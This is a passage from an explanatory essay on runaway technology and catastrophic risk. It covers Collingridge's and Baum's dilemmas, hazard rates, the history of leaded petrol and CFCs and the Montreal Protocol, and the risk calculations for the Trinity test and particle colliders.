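# Runaway technology and artificial intelligence: high benefits and devastating side effects

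## The argument and its terms

Technology is called runaway if it speeds up its own progress, if it advances faster than people can study and regulate its effects, or if no single party can stop it. Scientists and engineers have raised this concern about nuclear energy, climate control, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). The hard cases are technologies that people have excellent reasons to want but that could do worldwide damage before anyone understands them well enough to prevent it. A nerve gas with no peaceful use is an easier case, because a government gives up very little by banning it.

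The argument that such technologies need special care has four steps:

1. The technology brings large benefits.
2. The capability that yields those benefits can also cause devastating harm.
3. The technology advances faster than anyone can understand or control its effects.
4. People must therefore decide whether, when and how fast to proceed before the evidence is in.

The last step is a modest conclusion, since it includes no recommendation to stop. A society that holds back has also decided on thin evidence, and it gives up whatever benefits the technology would have brought.

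*Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied much the same reasoning to synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and AI. The researchers expected large benefits from these technologies but warned that they might develop unexpectedly fast, so governments that wait until a technology is about to arrive may react too late.

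Few people dispute the first premise. The second has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, people can do harm with the technology, as they can with a kitchen knife. On the strong reading, the benefits and dangers come from the same source, so nobody can keep the benefits without the dangers. The third premise is a claim about relative speed, and it may hold for one technology but not another.

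### Early statements of the idea

The strong reading goes back at least to *Can we survive technology?* (1955), in which the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that technological evolution was still accelerating. He held that its products were always beneficial, directly or indirectly, but tended to make the world less stable. Earlier societies had absorbed the strain by spreading over more territory, but the Earth was now running out of room. Von Neumann thought the danger was intrinsic to technological power, and he expected any attempt to separate useful subjects from harmful ones to "diffuse into nothing in a decade".

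In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) shifted the concern from the reach of machines to their speed. He cited checkers programs that could outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and warned that with a fast enough machine "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner studied the fear of technology out of control as a theme in political thought. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the best-known account of the timing problem, describing it as a dilemma between knowledge and control.

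Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended these fears to robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) observed that a machine or organism that copies itself can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also described how the danger builds up through small advances that are each sensible on their own. Joy wanted researchers to give up work on self-replicating technologies. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

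### Three senses of "runaway"

Joy and Kurzweil could agree that a technology was running away and still draw opposite lessons, partly because the word covers three separate claims.

A technology may speed up its own development. The standard example is an AI system that designs a more intelligent system, which then designs one more intelligent still. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) gives this idea, known as the intelligence explosion, at least some chance of being correct. If progress does accelerate in this way, past rates of progress are a poor guide, and the time left for deciding shrinks as the technology improves. That is a reason to prepare early, but it does not show that the technology is dangerous or that its owner could not switch it off.

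A technology may instead advance faster than people can study and regulate it. Even a technology that improves steadily can get ahead of them if its effects take decades to appear. Wiener argued that people may be able to criticize a machine in theory, but their criticism may come long after it is relevant. He wanted people's understanding of a machine to develop as fast as its performance. The remedies are to slow the technology or speed up the study of it. If neither is possible, Wiener thought, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

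A technology may also be one that no single party can stop. Harmful techniques are closely related to useful ones and have military value, so a country that cheats on a ban gains an advantage over those that keep it. Von Neumann concluded that a ban would need worldwide enforcement, and that an authority able to enforce it could exist only once the world had settled its international problems. The Future of Humanity Institute similarly warned that a single non-compliant country could pose severe problems. So restraint by one laboratory or government achieves little unless others join in, and the useful work is in making agreements and finding ways to verify them. Kurzweil's claim that technology is inevitable is stronger, because it rules out the possibility that several parties could together stop what none of them could stop alone.

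The distinction matters when judging a proposal. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research is a reason to prepare early, but not by itself a reason for a treaty. A treaty has more support if rival countries would carry on regardless, though that would not show whether the technology moves too fast to study.

### Kinds of harm

A side effect is a harm that nobody using the technology for its purpose intends, while misuse is deliberate harm. Joy gives the overuse of antibiotics as an example of unintended consequences, since doctors and patients wanted to cure infections but bred resistant bacteria. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with bottles he cannot sell. Baum describes a chess AI that turns the planet into a computer to find better moves and inadvertently kills everyone. The Future of Humanity Institute quotes the American judge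 Richard Posner on an example of misuse, in which terrorists spread an engineered smallpox virus through airports.

Intention separates side effects from deliberate harm, whatever the object was built for. The first atomic bomb was a weapon, but the physicists who wondered before the 1945 Trinity test whether it might ignite the atmosphere were worried about a side effect.

The two kinds of harm also call for different defences. A government can guard against misuse by restricting access, as it does with the rare materials needed for a nuclear weapon. Restricting access does much less against side effects, because careful and well-meaning users can cause them too. Knowledge of the effects helps, but the third premise is that this knowledge comes late.

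Harms also differ in whether humanity can recover. A global catastrophe seriously damages human well-being worldwide but leaves recovery possible. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed an estimated 3 to 6 percent of the world's population, and the world recovered. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a permanent collapse of civilization or a worldwide tyranny with no way out. Many writers treat existential catastrophes as extreme cases of global catastrophe, but keeping the terms apart makes it easier to see which one an argument is about. Baum's phrase "civilization could perish" could mean either, depending on whether the survivors manage to rebuild.

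### Collingridge's dilemma

According to Collingridge, regulators do not know what to control when a technology is young. Its design is still changing, and its harmful effects appear only after people have deployed it at scale and adjusted their lives to it. By the time these effects are clear, firms and users have a stake in the technology as it stands, and they resist changes to it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the difficulty of controlling these risks to differences between an innovation's benefits and its harms. The benefits tend to be expected, concrete and immediate, and to go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse and delayed, and everybody shares them. The article also draws on research into fisheries and similar resources by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who found that when nobody knows how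 much exploitation is safe, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate.

If the dilemma were literally true, regulation would be hopeless, but the record since 1980 does not support that. A new machine often does harm in a familiar way. Manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone cleaned them up, but the chemistry of exhaust gases was known, and regulators largely caught up. Even nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the strongest example of his dilemma, has a better record than its critics feared. The fire and meltdown at Chernobyl in 1986 killed roughly 35 people in the short term, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites a projection of about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. The article also estimates that coal-fired electricity caused 13,200 respiratory deaths in the United States in 2010 alone. Engineers could not calculate every way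 a reactor might fail, but they could build in several layers of protection. Reactors were also few enough, and their operators competent enough, that the operators could learn from small failures before large ones happened.

The article counts control that lags and then catches up as a success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage along the way. An existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition, so success in controlling smog is weak evidence about existential risk. The article also lists risks from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among those that have proved hardest to manage. General-purpose AI fits that description much better than a reactor does.

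### Baum's great downside dilemma

Collingridge's dilemma concerns when to act, whereas Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether to take the risk at all. In what he calls a great downside dilemma, civilization must decide whether to do something that would greatly improve the human condition if it succeeded but could end civilization if it failed.

Baum begins with an offer of a million dollars to play Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Most healthy, comfortable people will refuse. But a player who is broke and has a chronic illness that the money might cure has less to lose and more to gain at the same odds, so accepting may be reasonable. Whether to take the gamble therefore depends on what life would be like without it, as well as on the size of the risk.

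His most detailed example is stratospheric geoengineering, the injection of particles high into the atmosphere to block some sunlight and cool the planet. It looks feasible and affordable, but it would do nothing about ocean acidification and would change regional rainfall. The greatest danger comes from stopping. The particles fall out within about five to ten years, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If the injections stop, temperatures rise rapidly towards the level they would have reached without geoengineering, and farmers may not know which crops to plant because the suitable ones change too quickly.

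The injections can work as designed for decades and still leave the world more fragile. Stopping them would be so harmful that nobody sensible would do it in ordinary times, but a war or a pandemic might stop them anyway. Rapid warming would then strike a population already weakened by the first disaster, a "double catastrophe" that Baum thinks could end in human extinction.

But unchecked warming would also do harm. In some scenarios, heat and humidity across much of the Earth's land surface would at times be too high for mammals to cool themselves. In 2014 Baum thought the question had no good answer yet. But he found it quite plausible that civilization could endure the worst of ordinary warming but would collapse if the warming were sudden. In that case, he argued, it may be best to abstain, no matter how painful the warming or how unlikely the halt.

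That demanding view is consistent with the example of the roulette player, whose poverty and illness could justify the gamble, if circumstances count as desperate only when they threaten civilization's survival. Suffering alone would then not be enough, and a reader who gives more weight to the people living through the heat will disagree with Baum here. He makes the same comparison in numbers for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is capable across a wide range of domains. Suppose that launching it carries a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and that humanity without it has a 60 percent chance of dying out from something else. If success would remove the other threats, launching raises the chance of survival from 40 to 50 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, however, whereas the roulette player knows the number of chambers and risks only his own life.

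Baum names some technologies that escape the dilemma, including sustainable design (anything from bicycles to advanced solar power), nuclear fusion power and space colonization. They may disappoint or cost too much, but they do not add significantly to the risk of a civilization-ending catastrophe, and some reduce it. Von Neumann's claim that danger is intrinsic to technological power fits poorly with this list. The disagreement is partly one of degree, since Baum grants that fusion reactors could help make material for nuclear weapons, though with a lower risk than today's fission reactors. If Baum is right, the second premise needs a separate defence for each technology, including AI.

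### The hazard rate

Unlike a single pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, most of the risks in question persist year after year, so a small annual chance adds up. The usual measure is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is constant at λ per year, the chance of getting through *t* years without a catastrophe is exp(−λ*t*), and the chance of a catastrophe in that time is 1 − exp(−λ*t*). At 1 percent a year for 40 years, roughly a working lifetime, λ*t* is 0.4 and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−0.4), or about 33 percent.

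Baum relies on this reasoning when he cites an analysis that put the chance of nuclear war at 0.1 to 1 percent a year. Over hundreds or thousands of years, he writes, such a war becomes virtually certain, which is a problem for a geoengineering scheme that must run without interruption for centuries. At 1 percent a year, the formula supports his claim, giving a 95 percent chance of war within 300 years, but at 0.1 percent it takes 3,000 years to reach the same chance.

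The Future of Humanity Institute reports that participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford put the chance of a technologically induced global catastrophe in the next century above 10 percent, or about 0.1 percent a year if spread evenly. The institute valued all future economic activity at more than $2,000 trillion and assumed that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of it, which gives an expected loss of at least $200 billion a year. The weakest part of this calculation is the 10 percent figure, which is the opinion of conference participants.

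A constant hazard rate is an assumption, and runaway technology gives reason to doubt it. At a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe over 40 years is 33 percent. If people learn to manage the technology and the rate halves every ten years from that starting point, the chance falls to about 13 percent. If the technology gains power faster than people learn, and the rate doubles every ten years, the chance rises to nearly 90 percent.

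## Leaded petrol and CFCs: global harm found after decades of use

Thomas Midgley, an American engineer and chemist at General Motors, developed two of the most widely used chemical products of the twentieth century. Tetraethyl lead made petrol burn evenly in car engines, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) made refrigerators safe to keep in a kitchen. Both worked as promised, but they also did serious, unintended harm around the world. A public health official objected to leaded petrol before it went on sale, while CFCs had been on sale for more than forty years before anyone linked them to ozone depletion.

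### Leaded petrol

Petrol engines of the early 1920s suffered from knock, in which part of the fuel explodes before the flame from the spark plug reaches it. Knock wastes power, can damage the engine and gets worse the more the piston compresses the fuel, so engineers had to keep compression low, which made engines weak and inefficient. In December 1921 Midgley found that tetraethyl lead stopped knock at a dose of about one part in 1,300. The compound breaks down in the cylinder and leaves lead oxide, which interrupts the chain reactions that cause knock. Leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923. By the late 1930s about 90 percent of the petrol sold in the United States was leaded.

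The lead then leaves through the exhaust. People breathe in the finer particles and swallow some of the rest with dust, soil and food. Lead takes the place of calcium in the body and so disturbs the signals between nerve cells in a growing brain. It also collects in bone, which releases it over decades. In adults, lead raises blood pressure and damages the heart and arteries.

Lead was already known to be poisonous, and warnings about adding it to petrol came early. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, warned that lead dust could build up along busy roads. Midgley had to take time off in early 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924 five workers died and more than 30 fell ill at a New Jersey refinery that was making the additive.

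The US Surgeon General called a conference on the lead additive in May 1925. An executive of Ethyl, the company General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell it, described the additive as an "apparent gift of God". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard specialist in industrial disease, and Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, were more worried about slow poisoning of the public than about factory accidents. Henderson predicted that leaded petrol would be almost universal, and many cars would depend on it, before the public and the government noticed the damage. Collingridge described the same dilemma in 1980.

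A committee of experts then examined 252 drivers, garage workers and other men, and in 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban. It warned, however, that wider use might create hazards it had not been able to study, and asked for further research. For the next four decades, most of that research came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory depended on industry money. Kehoe held that some lead in the body was natural and that it did no harm below a threshold. In practice, anyone who wanted limits had to point to people who were visibly ill.

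In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson disputed the view that Americans' lead levels were natural, arguing that the average American carried about 100 times as much lead as people did before industrialization. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored lower on intelligence tests, although none had symptoms of poisoning.

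By then the United States was already cutting back on leaded petrol, partly to reduce smog. Carmakers fitted catalytic converters from the 1975 model year, and because lead ruins the catalyst, the new cars needed unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered cuts in lead on health grounds. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of actual harm. *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980* (Annest et al., 1983) reports that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent over those four years, closely following the decline in lead used in petrol.

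The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, but most poorer countries were still using it in 2002. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost 99 years after Clark's warning. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

Nobody knows the total harm precisely. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) credits the phase-out with preventing more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. That figure comes from Tsai and Hatfield's *Global Benefits from the Phaseout of Leaded Fuel* (2011), which extrapolates from better-studied countries to the rest of the world. In *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that the US population of 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 points per person. Because they had no national blood measurements from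 before 1976, they inferred earlier exposure from petrol sales.

Lead from all sources, including paint, cookware and battery recycling, still does great harm. *Global Health Burden and Cost of Lead Exposure in Children and Adults* (Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, 2023) estimates that in 2019 lead caused 5.5 million deaths from cardiovascular disease (range 2.3 to 8.3 million) and the loss of 765 million IQ points among children under five. The Global Burden of Disease study, a large international project on causes of death, estimates about 1.5 million deaths for 2021. Much of the gap arises because Larsen and Sánchez-Triana counted damage to the heart and arteries beyond what lead does by raising blood pressure. Neither figure isolates the share due to petrol.

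### How CFCs destroy ozone

Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which are toxic, and leaks sometimes killed whole families. In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues turned to CFCs, compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that do not burn and are barely toxic. Midgley demonstrated both properties at a meeting of chemists in 1930 by inhaling a lungful of CFC gas and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, foams and spray cans, and by 1974 annual production of the two main types had reached roughly 800,000 tonnes.

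The British chemist James Lovelock detected one of them in the air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s and wrote that it posed no conceivable hazard. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gas would eventually go. Their 1974 paper in *Nature* proposed that it would destroy ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The process runs as follows:

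1. CFCs do not react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they circulate there for decades and gradually drift up into the stratosphere.
2. High in the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light breaks the molecule and frees a chlorine atom (Cl).
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

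The last step releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can start again at step 3. It can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride. CFCs reach the stratosphere intact because of the same stability that made them safe in a kitchen. This fits the strong reading of the second premise, that benefit and danger have the same source, but only for CFCs and not for refrigeration in general.

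Producers replied that the theory was unproven. DuPont, the largest of them, promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. The threat also came to seem smaller as the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984.

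A year later, scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their Halley station was thinning dramatically every spring. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), the lowest reading of the year over Antarctica fell from 194 Dobson units in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994. Nobody had observed a value below 220 before 1979. (At 100 Dobson units, all the ozone overhead would form a layer one millimetre thick if brought down to ground-level pressure.)

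The models had left out reactions that happen in extreme cold. The Ozone Secretariat (2026), the UN office that serves the ozone treaties, explains that a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps frigid air over Antarctica each winter, and clouds form in the stratosphere. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, the stable chlorine compounds react and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone far faster than in step 4, through a cycle that does not need free oxygen atoms. Nobody had predicted the hole, although Molina and Rowland had been right that chlorine would destroy ozone.

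### The Montreal Protocol and the recovery

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole. The first version required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. But its design made it easy to tighten, and by 1992 the parties had agreed that industrial countries would stop producing CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Every country has ratified the protocol. The Ozone Secretariat says 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out so far.

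The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades or longer. Every four years the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP sponsor a scientific assessment. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), the 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Press estimates of the recovery date may already be getting a little later. In November 2025, IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) put Antarctic recovery in the late 2060s, and a year later The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*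 (2026) put it in the 2070s.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was among the smaller ones, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributes to an unusually powerful polar vortex. The 2026 hole averaged 9.6 million square miles, and would have been 1 to 2 million larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. The level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere is better evidence of recovery. It peaked around 2000 and has since fallen by about a third, relative to the level before the hole appeared.

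The treaty also has gaps. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* recounts that in 2018 scientists detected an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a gas that countries had supposedly phased out. Researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A larger problem is the Protocol's exemption for substances that factories use up as raw material for other chemicals. Negotiators allowed it because they assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found both assumptions wrong. According to their figures, reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, about 3.6 percent escapes, and the leaks could delay ozone recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11.

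### The world avoided

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world without the Protocol, in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting substances and their production grew by 3 percent a year. The model calculated chemistry, sunlight and winds together, so ozone loss could change temperatures and winds, which in turn changed the ozone.

By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 it had lost 67 percent. The polar holes lasted all year. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero by 2058. Changes in circulation had cooled the air there so much that the fast reactions that destroy ozone in the Antarctic hole began near the equator. By 2060 the summer ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes.

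The result depends on the growth rate. At 3 percent a year, production doubles about every 23 years and increases twelvefold between 1980 and 2065. Production had grown faster than this before 1974, so this was a reasonable assumption. But people would surely have reacted at some point, so the simulation is better read as showing the chemical effects of continued growth than as predicting what societies would have done. A geoscience blog post, *It’s official*, notes that the model also left out how the extra CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases, would have warmed the sea surface, and the chemical effects of more ultraviolet light in the lower atmosphere.

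The tropical collapse is the most disturbing part because measurements of that layer would have shown no sign of it for more than 70 years after 1980, and the loss would then have taken about five years. A ban in 2053 would have come too late because decades' worth of CFCs would already have been in the air.

Neither leaded petrol nor CFCs threatened human extinction as events unfolded. Lead killed and impaired people on an enormous scale, but populations and economies kept growing. The ozone loss that occurred was reversible. It is reasonable to infer from the simulation that a world without the Protocol would have suffered a global catastrophe, with far more skin cancer and eye disease and widespread damage to crops. According to an estimate in a UNEP speech, carried in EIN Presswire's *Protecting the ozone layer for people, nature and climate stability*, the Protocol will be preventing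 about 2 million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030. But the simulation did not model people or harvests, and it does not show that humanity would have died out.

Luck also helped limit the damage. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys far more ozone per atom than chlorine. If industry had used bromine instead of chlorine in its refrigerants, he argued, a catastrophic ozone hole could have opened everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before anyone knew how to explain it.

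### Why one ended so much sooner

The Montreal Protocol was agreed thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's prediction and came into force two years later, in 1989. The first serious restrictions on leaded petrol came about half a century after the first warnings, and the last sale almost a century after them. One might have expected leaded petrol to be restricted faster, because any country could have protected most of its own children by banning it at home. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so no country could protect its ozone layer alone. Only CFCs were therefore a runaway technology in the sense that no single party could stop them.

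Substitutes explain much of the difference. DuPont had looked for alternatives to CFCs in the 1970s but cut the work back around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. Once limits looked likely again, it had a reason to support them, since a ban would move its customers to newer, more expensive products that it could also sell. It came out in favour of international limits in 1986. Ethyl had no comparable replacement to offer. Midgley knew that alcohol also prevented knock, but petrol needed far more of it than of lead, and General Motors could not control the supply through a patent. Refineries could make better petrol without lead, but they would have needed new equipment, and Ethyl would have lost sales.

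Substitutes can have side effects too. Industry first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut them back through the Kigali Amendment to the Protocol. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

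Satellite maps also made the ozone hole easy to see, as a continent-sized patch of thin ozone, and the public understood skin cancer. A child who loses three IQ points to lead looks like any other child, and researchers can detect the loss only by comparing large groups. Kehoe's demand for visible illness was therefore almost impossible to meet at ordinary levels of exposure.

Having few producers helps a phase-out when they have something else to sell, but it can help them resist when they do not. A small group of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, which made negotiation and monitoring easier. Even fewer companies made tetraethyl lead, and in 2010 Innospec, by then the last major producer, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. The changeover from leaded petrol also depended on refineries, fuel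 importers and car owners in well over a hundred countries.

Finally, somebody has to pay for the change. In 1990 the parties to the Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for developing countries to comply, and China and India joined soon afterwards. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money. Leaded petrol had no equivalent treaty or fund. UNEP and its partners began a worldwide campaign against it only in 2002 and relied mainly on advice and persuasion. Until each country acted, its refineries avoided paying for new equipment and lead continued to harm its children.

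## The Trinity test and particle colliders: estimating the chance that an experiment ends the world

Leaded petrol and CFCs did their damage over decades, which gave scientists time to measure it. Some of the physicists who designed the first nuclear bomb had wondered whether it would set off a nuclear reaction in the air and kill everyone on Earth. Nobody would have survived to study that damage, so they had to calculate beforehand whether it could happen. Physicists faced the same problem in 1999, when newspaper reporters asked whether a new particle collider might destroy the planet. The dispute that followed clarified how far such calculations can be trusted.

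### The ignition calculation

Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) traces the worry that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere or ocean to 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might make hydrogen in the air and water fuse. Nuclei repel one another because they all carry positive charge, but in very hot matter they collide hard enough to fuse, and the fusion of light nuclei releases energy. If each heated region released enough energy to ignite the next, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere or ocean.

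In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report for the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists had designed the bomb, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained why this would not happen. The report is dated August 1946, although Hackaday and other popular accounts place it about six months before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943 that remains unpublished, so it is unclear how closely the wartime reasoning matched the later version.

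The 1946 calculation has three parts:

1. Energy gained. The most dangerous reaction in air is the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei, since oxygen and argon are more stable. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists assumed that they react whenever they touch.
2. Energy lost. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons radiate it away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes without heating the next layer.
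3. Comparison. The reaction can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss.

The loss was larger at every temperature, but the margin narrowed as the air got hotter. At around 120 billion degrees, the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain, though Konopinski and his colleagues thought such temperatures hardly possible. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to keep the reaction going at all. Heating that much air to the dangerous temperature would take all the energy from roughly 1,500 tonnes of fissile material, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. A larger ball would also cool faster, because the radiation would pick up extra energy from hot electrons on its way out.

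Their conclusion was less confident than this margin might suggest. They allowed a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. They also noted that even a reaction dying out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. Baum treats the decision to go ahead with Trinity as the first historical case of his great downside dilemma.

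In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, repeated the analysis with better methods and found that neither the air nor the sea could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. They calculated that a reaction in the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain, and a 20-million-megaton bomb to start it.

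### Three in a million

The best-known figure for the odds comes from Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, he reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also quotes his remark that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of ending mankind. Together, the two statements suggest that Compton did not consider three in a million a real chance.

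The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent investigated the three-in-a-million figure for *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) and could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced it. The Los Alamos report contains no probability of catastrophe and no basis for deriving one. When Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made up the number and that it was "far, far too large". But Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article, so Kent infers that Compton did state the figure and thought a risk of about that size was the most the war could justify. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone corresponds to about 7,000 expected deaths.

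No document shows that the scientists calculated a probability and then agreed to accept it. The record consists mostly of Compton's recollection and some gallows humour, including Enrico Fermi's offer to take bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. In October 1945, Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had required extrapolating further from known facts. He was arguing at the time that the hydrogen bomb was safe, so he had a reason to stress the contrast.

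### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, nuclear physicists greatly underestimated the yield of a bomb they had designed. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, about two and a half times the midpoint of their range. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

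The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as nearly inert. But fast neutrons from the explosion split lithium-7 too, producing more tritium. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the test as an example of a sound theory with a faulty model, because the physicists understood the relevant physics but left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. They made this mistake even though they were experts in a hard science and knew the stakes were high.

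An error as large as Castle Bravo's would have exceeded the margin of 1.6 in the ignition calculation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Konopinski and his colleagues, because they deliberately exaggerated the danger and found the thin margin only at temperatures no bomb could reach, while Castle Bravo's designers were giving their best estimate. Still, worst-case assumptions protect only against wrong values for the processes a calculation includes. The closing caveat of 1946 was about the possibility that the calculation had left a process out.

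### Strangelets, black holes and the vacuum

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In July 1999, shortly before the collider was due to start, *Scientific American* printed a letter about the danger of black holes and a reply from the physicist Frank Wilczek. He dismissed black holes but raised the possibility of a particle called a strangelet, which he compared to the fictional "ice-9" that freezes an ocean on contact. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that Wilczek considered such a disaster implausible, but press reports multiplied, and within the month Brookhaven's director had asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety review.

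The reviewers considered three ways a collision might destroy the Earth. It might create a black hole that swallows the planet. It might tip empty space into a more stable state, and the change would spread through the universe at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Or it might produce a strangelet, a lump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds that make up ordinary nuclei.

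*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how the strangelet disaster would unfold. A negatively charged strangelet comes to rest in ordinary matter, attracts a positively charged nucleus and absorbs it. If the enlarged strangelet becomes negative again, it absorbs another. At about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it is heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth, where it keeps growing until the whole planet has become a ball about 100 metres in radius.

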